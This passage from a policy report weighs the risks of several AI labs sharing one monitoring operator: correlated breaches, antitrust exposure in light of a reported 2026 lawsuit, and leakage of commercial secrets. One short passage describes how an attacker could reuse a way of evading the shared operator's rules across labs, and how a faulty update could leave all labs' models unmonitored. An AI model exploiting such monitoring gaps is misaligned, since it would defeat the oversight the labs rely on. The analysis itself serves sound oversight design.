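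Suppose three labs each hire a separate operator, and each operator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance that at least one lab loses data is about 14%, but the chance that all three do is about 1 in 8,000. With one shared operator, both chances are 5%. Sharing makes a breach less likely, but any breach exposes all three labs. The average number of labs affected is 0.15 a year in both cases, provided the shared operator's risk stays at 5%. Its larger store of secrets could attract better attackers, but it could also spend more on security than three small firms could.

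An attacker who learned to evade the shared operator's rules at one lab could use the same trick at the others. A bad update, like the one CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, could also stop the operator's monitoring at all three labs at once. If the operator had replaced the labs' own monitors, nobody would be watching any of their models until the operator fixed the fault. If it had been added alongside them, each lab's own monitor would keep running.

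### Antitrust law

Labs that share an operator are competitors co-operating, which can be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide group of customers. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

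The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," not to a lab that slows down by itself for safety. These are allegations, and they concern the pace of development rather than monitoring, but they suggest which features of a shared operator would be risky. Three labs would look much less like a cartel if each signed a separate contract and made its own decisions about alerts than if they jointly promised to pause any model the operator named. An agreement to ban any customer that one of them banned could also be risky, particularly if the customer turned out to be innocent.

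A shared operator would learn commercial secrets as well, including how heavily customers used each model and when the next one was due. If it revealed one lab's release date to another, even by asking an unusual question, it could help the labs coordinate. Separate teams for each lab would reduce this risk, and only a small central group would need to compare suspicious accounts. But if the teams couldn't talk to one another, an analyst who found a new kind of fault at one lab might be unable to warn the others.

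Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and, according to Huamani, wrote that the US government could help by mediating, or at least enabling, talks between labs. Stock exchanges already have a public procedure of this kind, through which the SEC can approve their plans for dividing up surveillance. If AI labs had one, a regulator could decide in advance what a shared operator may pass between them, and customers could object before the operator started work.
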